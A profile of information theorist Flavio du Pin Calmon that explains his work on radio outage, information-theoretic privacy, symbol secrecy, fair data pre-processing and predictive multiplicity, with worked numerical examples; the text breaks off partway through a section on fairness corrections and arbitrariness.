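# Flavio du Pin Calmon: from information-theoretic privacy to trustworthy machine learning

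## Training in Brazil and at MIT, to 2015

Flavio du Pin Calmon is an electrical engineer, trained in Brazil and at MIT, who works on information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another and of the limits on sending, compressing and hiding data. He has applied it to wireless networks, encryption, privacy, fair machine learning and language models, roughly in that order. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, lists him as Thomas D. Cabot Associate Professor of Electrical Engineering. He has held that title since January 2025, according to *News*, the announcements page of his research group, infotheorylab.

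### Wireless communications in Brazil

According to his Harvard profile (*Flavio P. Calmon*), Calmon earned a B.Sc. in communications engineering at the Universidade de Brasília, which later gave him an alumni honour, and then an M.Sc. in electrical engineering at the Universidade Estadual de Campinas (Unicamp). Michel Daoud Yacoub supervised him at Unicamp, where he defended his dissertation on 30 March 2009.

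The dissertation deals with two problems in radio, the first of which is outage. A link is in outage when the ratio of its signal to noise and interference from other transmitters falls below the level its receiver needs. Engineers usually compute the probability of outage for one link at a time. On a crowded channel, though, each signal interferes with all the others, so the links do not fail independently. In *Formulações Gerais e Exatas para a Probabilidade de Outage*, Calmon (2009) defined a joint outage probability, the chance that at least one link in a group is in outage, and derived an exact formula for it.

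Part of the result needs only arithmetic. If there is no noise and link i needs at least β times the combined power of the other links, it needs a share of at least β/(1+β) of the total power. If the required shares add up to one or more, at least one link is certain to fail. If their sum S is less than one, and the links have equal average power and fade according to the standard Rayleigh model, all N links succeed with probability (1 − S)^(N−1). For three links that each need a fifth of the total power, that probability is 0.4², or 16%.

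The second problem is diversity combining. A receiver with several antennas gets several copies of a signal, which rarely all fade at once. It can pick the strongest copy or weight each copy by its quality and add them up. Calmon and Yacoub (2009), in *MRCS*, analysed a hybrid in which several receivers each compute the weighted sum and the system picks the best result. Cellular networks already did this when a phone moved between base stations, but according to the dissertation nobody had identified it as a separate combining method. The paper's main result is an exact expression for the average output signal-to-noise ratio.

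In an appendix to the dissertation, Calmon recounts how the work developed. The combining paper began as a question in a take-home exam that Yacoub set in 2007. For the outage formula, he started with the simplest case he could find, identical links with identical targets. He solved it for three signals, checked the integral against simulations, went on to four and five, and only then saw the pattern. He advised later students to solve the easy case, understand why the answer is what it is, and generalise from there. Papers on both subjects appeared at a Brazilian conference in September 2008, and the outage result appeared at the IEEE's Globecom meeting in New Orleans that December.

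### Privacy against statistical inference

Calmon's doctoral adviser at MIT was Muriel Médard, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science. In 2012 he presented papers on privacy and on encryption at the Allerton Conference, an annual meeting on communication and control.

The entropy of a variable S is the average number of bits it takes to describe its value:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

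A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because its outcome is mostly predictable. Write H(S|Y) for the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, after someone has seen another variable Y. The mutual information is the difference,

I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y),

which is the average number of bits that observing Y reveals about S. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

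In *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, Calmon and Nadia Fawaz (2012), who was then at the technology company Technicolor, used this quantity to measure information leakage, meaning how much released data reveals about something its owner wants kept private. In their model, a user has data X, such as film ratings, and wants to send it to a company in return for recommendations. X is correlated with something private, S, such as the user's politics, so the user sends a distorted version, Y, instead. The adversary is the company, which follows the rules but tries to infer S. It has unlimited computing power and knows both the joint distribution of S and X and the distortion rule.

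Why measure the threat by mutual information? Calmon and Fawaz started from a more general picture, in which the adversary holds a belief about S, pays a cost when the belief is poor, and revises it after seeing Y. The privacy loss is the average fall in that cost. If the cost is the logarithmic one, −log of the probability that the adversary gave to the true value, then the lowest achievable cost is H(S) before the release and H(S|Y) after it. The loss is then I(S;Y). The design problem is this:

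choose p(y|x) to minimise I(S;Y), subject to E[d(X,Y)] ≤ Δ.

Here p(y|x) is the probability of releasing y when the data are x, d measures how far y is from x, and Δ is the largest average distortion the service can tolerate. The release depends on S only through X.

This is a convex problem. The unknowns are the entries of a table of probabilities. The distortion limit is linear in them, and the leakage is convex, though not linear. If a coin toss decides which of two release rules to use, the leakage to an adversary who sees the result is the average of the two rules' leakages. Hiding the result can only lower the leakage or leave it the same. The leakage is convex because a mixture of two rules therefore never leaks more than their average. In a convex problem, any rule that small changes cannot improve is the best rule overall, and standard software can find it. Calmon's later method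 for reducing discrimination in training data has the same mathematical form.

For example, suppose S is a fair bit and X equals S with probability 0.9. Releasing X unchanged leaks 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about S, and an adversary who guesses that S equals X is right 90% of the time. Flipping X with probability 0.25 before release gives a bit Y that agrees with S with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. This reduces the leakage to about 0.119 bits and the adversary's best accuracy to 70%, but makes a quarter of the released bits wrong. If the release must be a single bit and may be wrong at most a quarter of the time, no rule does better, because averaging any rule with its mirror image, in which 0 and 1 trade places, gives a symmetric flip that leaks no more.

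### The comparison with differential privacy

By 2012 computer scientists already had a prevalent definition of privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had introduced in 2006. A randomised computation satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two databases s₁ and s₂ that differ in one person's entry, and for any set B of possible outputs,

P(Y ∈ B | s₁) ≤ e^ε · P(Y ∈ B | s₂).

With a small ε, one person's data can barely change the probability of any result.

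Calmon and Fawaz proved that differential privacy does not in general bound information leakage. For any ε and any number of bits, some ε-differentially private mechanism will leak at least that many bits on average for some database. Their proof uses a query that counts the people in the database who have some property. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε makes the answer ε-differentially private. But if the records are correlated so that the true count is always a multiple of k, an adversary can remove the noise by rounding the answer to the nearest multiple of k.

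As an illustration with numbers that are not from the paper, let ε be 0.1, a strict setting, and let the count be equally likely to be any multiple of 100 from 0 to 102,300, which gives 1,024 possibilities, or 10 bits. The rounding gives the right count more than 99% of the time, and by the bound in the proof, at least 8.9 bits leak. Calmon and Fawaz added a harsher variant, in which the records are also ordered so that a count of y means that the first y people have the property. The adversary then learns everybody's entry with probability as close to one as desired.

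The theorem is correct, but it compares two different guarantees. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the output. In the counterexample, the leak comes from the correlation between records, and changing any one person's entry would barely alter the probabilities. Differential privacy therefore protects someone who worries about taking part, but not someone who wants the fact itself to stay hidden.

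Calmon and Fawaz conceded in the same paper that their method must be given the joint distribution of S and X, a serious drawback compared with differential privacy, which requires no knowledge of the data's distribution. They suggested designing for the worst case over a set of candidate distributions, but did not work this out.

In a 2014 follow-up, *Managing your Private and Public Data*, Salamatian, Zhang, Calmon, Fawaz and others addressed this difficulty by estimating the distribution from people who publish both kinds of data. They proved that the error in the leakage shrinks as the estimate improves, and they grouped similar users into clusters to keep the optimisation small enough to solve. On a dataset of television ratings and political affiliation that they had collected, they achieved perfect privacy, meaning that the released data was independent of the user's politics, at a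 distortion of 15%.

This result is encouraging, but the general guarantee behind it is weak. If the estimated and true distributions differ by a total of d, the leakage estimate can be off by up to 3d·log(|S||X|/d), where |S| and |X| are the numbers of possible values of the secret and the profile. For a yes-or-no secret, a thousand possible profiles and a total error of only 0.01, the bound is 0.53 bits, more than half of the one bit that such a secret can contain. The actual discrepancy may be much smaller.

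### Symbol secrecy

The encryption work starts from Claude Shannon's result that an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns nothing from an encrypted message only if the secret key has at least as much entropy as the message. Practical keys are far shorter, so such an eavesdropper can try every key and narrow the message down to a list of candidates that includes the true one. The research concerns how much that list reveals about the message's individual symbols.

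*Lists that are smaller than their parts* (2012) introduced a measure for this, symbol secrecy, which Calmon, Médard and colleagues (2015) developed at length in *Hiding Symbols and Functions*. The colleagues included Mayank Varia of MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Ken Duffy of Maynooth University in Ireland. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, sponsored Calmon and Varia. For a message of n symbols, the ε-symbol secrecy of a scheme is the largest fraction t/n such that the scheme leaks at most ε bits per symbol about any group of t or fewer symbols. When ε is zero, it is the largest fraction for which every such group stays perfectly hidden.

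Older measures average the leakage over the whole message, which can hide a serious failure. Suppose a scheme sends the first bit of an n-bit message in the clear and protects the rest perfectly. The leakage per symbol is 1/n, which vanishes for long messages, so the scheme passes the usual test of "weak secrecy". Its symbol secrecy is zero for any ε below one bit, because one symbol is completely exposed.

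If all messages are equally likely and the key is a fraction L of the message's length, then symbol secrecy, the perfectly hidden fraction of the message, cannot exceed L. Calmon and colleagues showed that a known family of error-correcting codes, the maximum distance separable codes, reaches this limit exactly. With a two-bit message and a one-bit key, for example, the obvious scheme encrypts one bit and sends the other openly, which exposes half the message. A better scheme encrypts the first bit and openly sends only whether the two bits are equal. The eavesdropper still has two candidate messages, as in the obvious scheme, but each bit taken alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For longer messages, the general construction likewise sends some sums of the symbols openly and encrypts the others.

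The open part does not depend on the key and can be most of the message, so one practical proposal was for a distributor to store it on users' devices in advance and send the small encrypted part later.

The result assumes that all messages are equally likely, which is not true of uncompressed text. It also allows the eavesdropper to learn some functions of the message. In the two-bit example, the eavesdropper knows neither bit but knows whether they match. More generally, an eavesdropper who sees only the parity of n random bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even) learns nothing about any n−1 of them. Symbol secrecy is then (n−1)/n, which is nearly perfect for large n, even though the eavesdropper knows the parity exactly.

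In the 2014 MIT News article *Raising cryptography's standards*, Calmon said that cryptographers usually responded to the work on symbols by immediately asking, "What about functions of the plaintext?" He added that standard definitions of security cover exactly those functions. For example, an encryption scheme might hide a Social Security number and still reveal its last four digits.

### Principal inertia components

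Calmon and his co-authors developed an answer that uses a set of numbers between 0 and 1 called principal inertia components. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017), published two years after the thesis, gives the fullest account.

Suppose that Alice sees X and Bob sees Y. Each computes a number from what they see, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and they want their numbers to correlate as strongly as possible. The first component, λ₁, is the square of the best correlation they can reach. The second is the square of the best correlation they can reach with functions that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. When X and Y take finitely many values, the components are the squared singular values of the matrix with entries p(x,y)/√(p(x)p(y)), leaving out the largest, which is always 1.

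MIT News also explains the components geometrically, using a cipher with three possible messages, drawn as the corners of a triangle. Each ciphertext is a point inside, nearer to the corners that it makes more likely. If the points cluster together, the eavesdropper learns little from seeing one ciphertext rather than another. The components measure how far the points spread, and they take their name from moments of inertia, which measure how far a body's mass spreads from its centre.

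They are useful for the cryptographers' question because 1 − λ₁ is the smallest mean-squared error achievable when estimating any function of X, scaled this way, from Y. If λ₁ is close to zero, every such function is hard to estimate, including those the designer did not consider. In the parity example λ₁ equals 1, which reveals the leak that symbol secrecy does not detect.

Two yes-or-no variables have only one component. If both are fair bits that disagree with probability δ, the component equals (1−2δ)². In the earlier illustration, the component between S and the untouched X is (1−0.2)² = 0.64. After the random flip, the component between S and the release is (1−0.6)² = 0.16. This is the original component multiplied by the flip's own component, 0.5² = 0.25. In general, further processing multiplies every component by at most the added step's λ₁. In this example, the adversary's edge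 over a blind guess is half the square root of the component, so the flip reduces it from 40 percentage points to 20. For variables with more values, Calmon and colleagues proved that the edge is at most of the order of √λ₁.

These bounds also ease the objection that the joint distribution is unknown, because they require only the distribution of the secret and an upper limit on the components. Statisticians have established methods for estimating the components, but these methods still require samples.

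The newer part of this work is its use of the whole set of components to bound what an adversary can estimate. The mathematics goes back to the 1930s and 1940s, and information theorists had used the largest component for decades. Calmon and colleagues credit Kang and Ulukus with an earlier proof of the shrinkage rule, in work on distributed coding. Maxim Raginsky of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, whom MIT News asked for an outside view, said that the work showed "there are limits to what an adversary can infer" from systems that fall short of perfect secrecy. He said that the techniques had a history in statistics but "the information-theoretic implications are all new," which is a little generous given the earlier work in information theory.

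Calmon (2015) brought together symbol secrecy, the estimation bounds and the components in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Information-theoretic metrics for security and privacy*. He also returned to the 2012 problem, asking when a user can release something informative about X while revealing nothing about S. According to the later paper, if X has no more possible values than S, the user can do this exactly when the smallest component between S and X is zero. In the one-bit illustration that component is 0.64, so the user can achieve perfect privacy only by releasing pure noise.

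More data helps, because the smallest component falls exponentially with the number of independent samples. For ten independent copies of the bit, it is 0.64¹⁰, or about 0.012. A user who releases only the parity of the ten bits reveals one bit about X and leaks less than 0.01 bits about the ten secrets, without adding any noise. Any information about X counts as useful in the theorem, but it is hard to think of a recommendation service that could use the parity.

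## IBM Research and first work on fair machine learning, 2015–2019

After his doctorate, Calmon went to IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. According to his IEEE Information Theory Society biography, he was the first Data Science for Social Good postdoctoral fellow there.

IBM researchers Saška Mojsilović and Kush Varshney founded the fellowship to apply data science to problems such as health, hunger and disaster response. IBM Research (2016) announced twelve-week summer places for graduate students and a one-year post for a postdoctoral researcher. In a call for applicants that a blog reprinted as *Signal boost* (2016), Varshney wrote that fellows would work with IBM staff on projects for charities, social enterprises and government agencies. By September 2019 IBM had awarded 36 fellowships, according to Data Collaboratives, a website about such partnerships.

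In one project, in the summer of 2016, visiting doctoral student Subhabrata Majumdar tried to predict which primates could carry the Zika virus, so that health workers could look for it in animals before it reached people. In *Hunting Zika Virus using Machine Learning*, Majumdar (2017) named Calmon and Dennis Wei among his mentors. The data covered 376 primates and eight diseases but had only 26 positive entries, so the team filled in missing animal traits statistically and modelled the diseases together. Calmon co-authored the resulting study, published in 2019. According to the Cary Institute's *New model IDs primate species with potential to spread Zika*, the study's model identified known carriers of related viruses with 82% accuracy and gave the tufted capuchin, among others, a Zika risk score above 90%.

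### Group fairness

Calmon began working on discrimination with the same colleagues. In April 2017, he, Wei, Varshney and Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy, all then at IBM, released a preprint titled *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*. By the time the finished paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that December, Bhanukiran Vinzamuri of IBM had joined as an author and Calmon had moved to Harvard.

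A model trained on past decisions can learn the discrimination in them. Deleting race or sex from the data does not solve this, because other features are correlated with them. US mortgage lenders who "redlined" whole districts, for example, could discriminate by race without asking an applicant's race. In US law, the open use of a protected attribute is called disparate treatment, and markedly different outcomes for different groups are called disparate impact, whether or not anyone intended them.

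Group fairness requires that a model's decisions or errors not differ too much between groups, such as those defined by race or sex. Calmon and his co-authors focused on decisions, requiring that each group receive the favourable outcome at a similar rate. They combined this with a form of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should be treated similarly whatever their group. Engineers can try to make a model fairer by changing the training data, the learning algorithm or the finished model's decisions. Calmon and his co-authors changed the data, because the altered dataset works with any learning algorithm and its owner can also publish it.

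### Optimized pre-processing

In *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017), each record has a protected attribute D, other features X, and a yes-or-no outcome Y, such as whether a bank approved a loan. (In the MIT privacy problem, Y stood for the released data.) The method leaves D alone and replaces X and Y with new values, X̂ and Ŷ, which it draws at random. The unknown is the table of probabilities for that draw, and the problem is this:

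choose p(x̂,ŷ|x,y,d) to minimise the distance between p(x̂,ŷ) and p(x,y), subject to

|p(ŷ|d₁)/p(ŷ|d₂) − 1| ≤ ε for each outcome ŷ and each pair of groups d₁ and d₂, and

E[δ((x,y),(X̂,Ŷ)) | d,x,y] ≤ c for each combination of d, x and y.

The optimisation minimises how much the altered dataset as a whole differs from the original. If the difference is small, a model trained on the altered data should learn roughly what it would have learned from the original.

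The first constraint, group fairness, limits the ratio between any two groups' outcome rates. The authors based it on the "80% rule" in US employment guidelines, under which a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. Setting ε to 0.25 gives that rule for the favourable outcome. They caution that a ratio can be a strict test when an outcome is rare. If one group's rate is 1% and another's is 1.2%, the ratio exceeds the limit set by an ε of 0.1, although the groups differ by only two people in a thousand.

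In the second constraint, δ is a penalty that the user assigns to each possible change, such as turning a very low credit score into a very high one, and c is the largest average penalty allowed for a person of that kind. Without this limit, the method could replace each person's record with a random one from the population. This would preserve the dataset's overall statistics and make outcomes independent of race, but the result would be useless because nobody's own history would count. The constraint applies to each combination separately because an average over the whole population could still let this happen to small groups.

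Like the privacy problem, this problem is convex for the usual measures of distance, because both the new joint distribution and the groups' outcome rates are linear in the unknown probabilities.

A new applicant has no outcome to alter yet, so when the trained model is in use, the method randomises only the applicant's features, using the same table averaged over the outcomes that such a person is likely to have. This step requires the applicant's race or sex, and the fairness guarantee assumes that the model may use it too. Calmon and his co-authors acknowledged that this may count as disparate treatment. If the law forbids it, the guarantee needs a further condition, which makes the optimisation problem non-convex. Because the features are randomised, the model can also receive different features for two applicants with identical records.

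### The link to the privacy problem

The 2012 privacy problem and the 2017 fairness problem both look for a random alteration of data that weakens one statistical link without spoiling the rest. They differ in which link it is and in what they minimise:

| | Privacy, 2012 | Fairness, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute | The secret, S | Race, sex or another protected attribute, D |
| Data to alter | The user's data | The features and the outcome |
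| Link to weaken | Between S and everything released | Between D and the new outcome |
| Measure of the link | Mutual information | Largest ratio between groups' outcome rates |
| Limit on changes | On average over all users | For each kind of person |
| Quantity to minimise | The information leakage | The change in the joint distribution |

The third row matters most. The fairness method leaves each person's race in the altered dataset, and the altered features may still be correlated with race.

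The outcome does become a poor clue to a person's group, however, and in the preprint Calmon and colleagues made this exact. Suppose that every group's outcome rates are within a factor of 1 ± ε of a common target, p_T. Someone who sees only the outcome and makes the best possible guess at the group is right with probability

Σ_y max_d p(y|d)p(d) ≤ (1+ε) Σ_y p_T(y) max_d p(d) = (1+ε) max_d p(d).

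The last factor is the success rate of a blind guess. With two groups of equal size and an ε of 0.1, knowing the outcome can raise the guesser's accuracy from 50% to at most 55%. Conversely, if an algorithm can guess people's race from their outcomes much better than this, the data break the fairness limit.

### Tests on crime and income data

The first dataset came from the news organisation ProPublica, which in 2016 had reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Calmon and his co-authors used the underlying records of who reoffended, rather than the tool's scores, with three features: age group, number of prior crimes and severity of the charge.

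In the preprint they treated race and sex together as protected and set ε to 0.1. Before the transformation, 59.3% of African-American men in the data had reoffended, compared with 43.0% of Caucasian men, 39.3% of African-American women and 36.7% of Caucasian women. Afterwards the rate was 40.4% for both groups of men and unchanged for women. This reduced the gap between the highest and lowest rates from 62% of the lowest rate to 10%, the limit set by ε.

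Calmon and his co-authors had set the penalties so that the method would almost never change "did not reoffend" to "reoffended". To bring the rate for African-American men down from 59.3% to 40.4%, it must therefore have changed about a third of their "reoffended" labels to "did not reoffend". (The penalties described in the preprint would allow a quarter at most, so the description and the figures do not quite match.) This corrects a bias if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, but it makes the labels wrong if the recorded rates differ because the conduct does. The optimisation is the same in both cases, and the co-authors said explicitly that they were demonstrating technical feasibility and not commenting on the social questions.

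For the conference paper they trained two standard models, logistic regression and random forests, on the altered data. They used 7,214 COMPAS records, with race as the protected attribute, and 32,561 records from the US census-based Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute. The task on the Adult data was to predict high income from age and education. They compared their method with leaving the data alone, deleting the protected attribute, and learning fair representations (LFR), a method Richard Zemel and colleagues had published in 2013.

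They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They measured discrimination by the gap used in the first constraint, computed on the model's predictions for people outside the training data.

On COMPAS, deleting race barely reduced accuracy but left much of the discrimination in place. The new method brought discrimination close to its targets of 0.05 and 0.1, but lost more accuracy than LFR. The paper reports these results only in graphs, where the AUC for logistic regression ranges from about 0.675 to 0.715, so the loss was at most about 0.04. That is nearly a fifth of the 0.215 by which an AUC of 0.715 exceeds random guessing. On the Adult data, deleting sex reduced discrimination considerably and the new method reduced it further, with some loss of accuracy, while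 LFR at its recommended settings achieved little. Calmon and colleagues did not claim that their method outperformed LFR, since adjusting the settings of either method would change the comparison.

### Limits and later use

The conference published its four anonymous reviews of *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, which cover the paper's main weaknesses. One reviewer thought that LFR was simply better on COMPAS, and that the losses in accuracy were large enough to raise doubts about practical use. Another objected to the number of settings, including a penalty for every kind of change, and asked for guidance on choosing them. Tightening the fairness limit also makes the limit on individual changes harder to meet, and vice versa. In one of the preprint's COMPAS tests, with c at 0.25, there was no solution once ε fell to about 0.2.

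The most serious objection concerned the amount of data. The method assumes that the joint distribution of D, X and Y is known, but in practice it uses the frequencies in the training set. A reviewer pointed out that the submitted error bound did not show the number of possible records, which doubles with every yes-or-no feature. The published bound includes that number. In the COMPAS test, the preprint's categories give 18 possible combinations of features, or 72 possible records with race and outcome included. Ten more yes-or-no features would raise this to 73,728, about ten times the number of people in the dataset. The method in this form suits data with a few coarse features, and the authors suggested merging categories when there are more. The limit on changes to each person's record does not depend on the estimated distribution, so it holds even when the estimate is poor.

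The team released its code. In a 2018 tutorial note, Calmon and colleagues explained that the program first checks whether the chosen limits allow any solution. They also wrote that the method greatly reduces discrimination "without major reduction in the accuracy" of the models, a more favourable assessment than the reviewer's. A journal version followed in October 2018, according to Varshney's curriculum vitae (2026). Varshney and Ramamurthy also co-authored AI Fairness 360, a collection of algorithms for detecting and reducing bias that IBM made available to anyone, as New Atlas reported.

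Other researchers took up the same approach. *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) posed another convex problem for altering data within a distortion limit, and proved that, under mild assumptions, altering the data this way works better than correcting a model's decisions afterwards.

### Harvard and the first grants

Calmon joined Harvard's engineering school in 2017 as an assistant professor of electrical engineering, one of six new faculty members. He told Sarah Wu of the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, that he hoped to encourage engineering students to consider the social impact of their work, and that it was more important than ever for them to be part of that debate. Her article, *With Six New Hires, SEAS Continues Growing Faculty*, misspells his name as "Clamon".

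In 2019 he received a CAREER award, a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for researchers early in their careers. Harvard SEAS's *Calmon and Wordsworth awarded NSF CAREER Grants* gives the subject as fairness in machine learning. The NSF's abstract for the award, number CCF-1845852, which the grants database Grantome reproduces, sets out four aims:

- to identify the features of a dataset that may lead to discrimination;
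- to produce new representations of data that ensure fairness;
- to find the fundamental trade-offs between fairness, distortion and accuracy;
- to determine how a limited number of samples affects the detection and reduction of discrimination.

The last two address questions the 2017 paper left open. Its experiments showed how much accuracy one method lost, but not whether another method could have lost less. The grant proposed to look for limits that hold for every algorithm, much as Shannon's theorem on secret keys holds for every cipher. Calmon also won a 2019 Amazon Research Award for a related project, *Building the Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*.

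The NSF abstract justifies the research on the grounds that algorithms increasingly influence loans, hiring, bail and sentencing, and may reinforce the biases in their data. Calmon's profiles from his years as an assistant professor give no personal reason for taking up the subject. One at Harvard does not mention fairness and describes his goals in terms of the limits of learning from data and security and privacy mechanisms based on those limits. In another, *Prof. Flavio du Pin Calmon*, he lists fairness directly after privacy among the applications of his work in information theory, inference and statistics.

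## The Harvard laboratory and the study of arbitrary predictions, 2019–2024

At Harvard, Calmon runs the Information Theory Laboratory, whose stated aim is to build the mathematical foundations of reliable and trustworthy machine learning and AI. Its members work on core information theory, on algorithms for privacy, safety and reliability, and on applications such as fair machine learning and coded computing, which adds redundancy to a computation so that it can finish even if some machines fail. On its *Research* page, the lab lists the NSF, Google, IBM, Amazon and Oracle Research as funders. It says it relies on theorems because solutions guided by theory "can massively outperform trial-and-error heuristics".

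### Students and collaborators

Between 2022 and 2025, infotheorylab announced four doctoral defences. Hao Wang defended in May 2022 and joined the MIT-IBM research laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In May 2023, the group announced the defences of Hsiang Hsu, who joined JPMorgan Chase, and Wael Alghamdi. Lucas Monteiro Paes defended in May 2025 and joined Apple, which had named him one of its scholars in AI and machine learning in 2024.

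Wang, Hsu and Alghamdi worked with Calmon on a method, published in 2022, for making classifiers fair when they choose among more than two outcomes. Alghamdi also worked on differential privacy. Facebook Research's profile of Hsu as a 2021 fellow, *Hsiang Hsu*, lists privacy, fairness and continual learning among his interests. He later wrote several of the group's papers on arbitrary predictions. A 2022 paper on personalised prediction by Monteiro Paes, Carol Long, Berk Ustun and Calmon, listed in ML Anthology's *Long, Carol*, examines when a dataset is large enough to show that a model's use of traits such as sex or age benefits every group that discloses them.

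Ustun, of the University of California San Diego, also co-wrote Calmon's first paper on arbitrary predictions. Shahab Asoodeh works with Calmon on differential privacy, as do Oliver Kosut and Lalitha Sankar of Arizona State University. In 2022, Calmon, Asoodeh, Haewon Jeong and Mario Diaz presented a tutorial on information-theoretic tools for responsible machine learning. Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard co-wrote several of Calmon's later papers on language models, according to ML Anthology's *Calmon, Flavio*.

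### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Suppose a lender trains a model to decide on loans, but another model would have been just as accurate and approved different people. Some applicants' results then depend on which model the lender happened to choose. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He was concerned with which explanation is right when equally good models explain the data differently.

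Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, turned to the people whom the models judge. Their paper appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2020. They start from a baseline model h₀, the one a developer would normally deploy, and consider every model of the same type whose error rate is at most ε higher. This collection is the Rashomon set, and the problem has predictive multiplicity if any model in it contradicts the baseline about anyone. For n people, they measure the extent of the conflict in two ways:

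ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max_h 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max_h (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Here h ranges over the Rashomon set, and 1[·] equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one rival model's prediction differs from the baseline's, and the rival may vary from person to person. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single rival.

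For example, suppose a baseline model and two rivals each misclassify 10 people out of 100, and no two models misclassify the same person. Each rival disagrees with the baseline on 20 people: the 10 that the baseline gets wrong and the 10 that the rival gets wrong. Discrepancy is therefore 20%. Ambiguity is 30%, because 30 people get a different prediction from at least one rival than from the baseline.

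When two yes-or-no predictions conflict, one of them must be wrong. Marx and colleagues used this to prove that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, and the example reaches that limit exactly. The limit is low for accurate models, but models that predict crime are seldom accurate, so it allows their predictions to conflict more often.

The authors tested linear models on eight datasets about rearrest and failure to appear in court. Two came from the COMPAS records that Calmon had used in his 2017 fairness tests, one about rearrest for any crime and the other for violent crime. To compute ambiguity, they searched for the most accurate linear model that would reverse the prediction for each person, one person at a time. They counted a person as affected if that model's error was within ε of the baseline's.

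In the COMPAS data on rearrest for any crime (5,380 records), the baseline misclassified 32.7% of the people in the training data. With ε set to one percentage point, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In predictions of rearrest for violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for Caucasians.

The 44% is a worst case, since a developer would rarely search for a model that reverses one person's prediction. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 models with a standard statistical package, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. They regarded these figures as underestimates, because the package explores only some of the possible models. The full search is the relevant search for a defendant who wants to contest a prediction, because it shows whether an equally defensible model would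 have made the opposite prediction. The lower figures better indicate how often ordinary modelling choices change a result.

The group most affected also depends on the task and the measure. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, extended both measures to models that output a risk score. In predictions of rearrest, they found an ambiguity of 39% for African Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics.

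### Rashomon capacity

Counting reversed decisions can exaggerate a disagreement. If one model gives a person a 49% chance of repaying a loan and another gives 51%, they barely differ, but a cut-off at 50% turns this into a refusal and an approval. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, therefore measured how far apart the scores are for each person x:

m(x) = 2^C(x), where C(x) = sup_P inf_q E_{h∼P} D(h(x) ‖ q).

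Each model h assigns x a set of class probabilities, h(x). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one probability distribution is from another. P gives each model in the Rashomon set a weight, and the centre q is the distribution with the smallest weighted average divergence from the models' class probabilities. C(x) is the largest average divergence from the centre that any choice of weights can produce. It resembles the principal inertia components of Calmon's thesis, which also measure how far a set of distributions spreads from its centre.

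C(x) is also a channel capacity, Shannon's limit on how much information a communication channel can carry. The channel's input is the choice of model and its output is the predicted class, so the capacity is the most information, in bits, that the class can provide about which model produced it. With two classes, m(x) is 1 if all the models give x the same score, because the output provides no information about the model. It is 2 if one model assigns probability 1 to one class and another model assigns probability 1 to the other, because the output can provide one bit.

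Hsu and Calmon compared two sets of models. In the first, three models put the probability of a class at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60. In the second, two models put it at 0.85 and 0.10. The lowest and highest probabilities in each set lead to opposite decisions, so both cases count equally toward ambiguity. Rashomon capacity is about 1.01 for the first set and 1.37 for the second. The second figure looks low for such different scores, and Hsu and Calmon acknowledged that the measure can seem small in such cases.

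They also proved that for c classes, c models are enough to give the full capacity for any one person. With two classes, these are the models with the highest and lowest scores for that person. An auditor can therefore adjust a trained model's weights to push one person's score up or down until the model's average loss leaves the permitted range. In Hsu and Calmon's tests, this method exposed more disagreement than retraining from different random starting points. It still takes a lot of computation for a large dataset, because the auditor must repeat it for each person.

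### Fairness corrections and arbitrariness

*Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (2023), by Long, Hsu and colleagues, showed that a fairness requirement can increase arbitrariness, even though it rules out some of the competing models. In one example, a classifier accepts everyone above a cut-off on a single score. One cut-off is the most accurate, but it leaves a gap of 0.15 between two groups' error rates. When the gap is limited to 0.1, two different cut-offs tie for best, and anyone scoring between them is accepted under one and refused under the other.

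They also proved that accuracy and group fairness together do not limit ambiguity. For example, eleven models could each be wrong about a different eleventh of the population, with their errors spread evenly across groups. Each model would be about 91% accurate for every group, but every person would receive conflicting predictions.

Long and colleagues trained ten models of each of three standard types, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance choices in training. They then applied existing fairness corrections to each model. One dataset consisted of 50,000 records from ENEM, Brazil's college entrance exam. The models predicted whether a student's humanities score fell in the upper or lower class, and the researchers compared the results for White and Asian students with those for all others. They measured unfairness as the average of two gaps between the groups, one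 in true-positive rates and one in false-positive rates. The corrections cut this average from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%.

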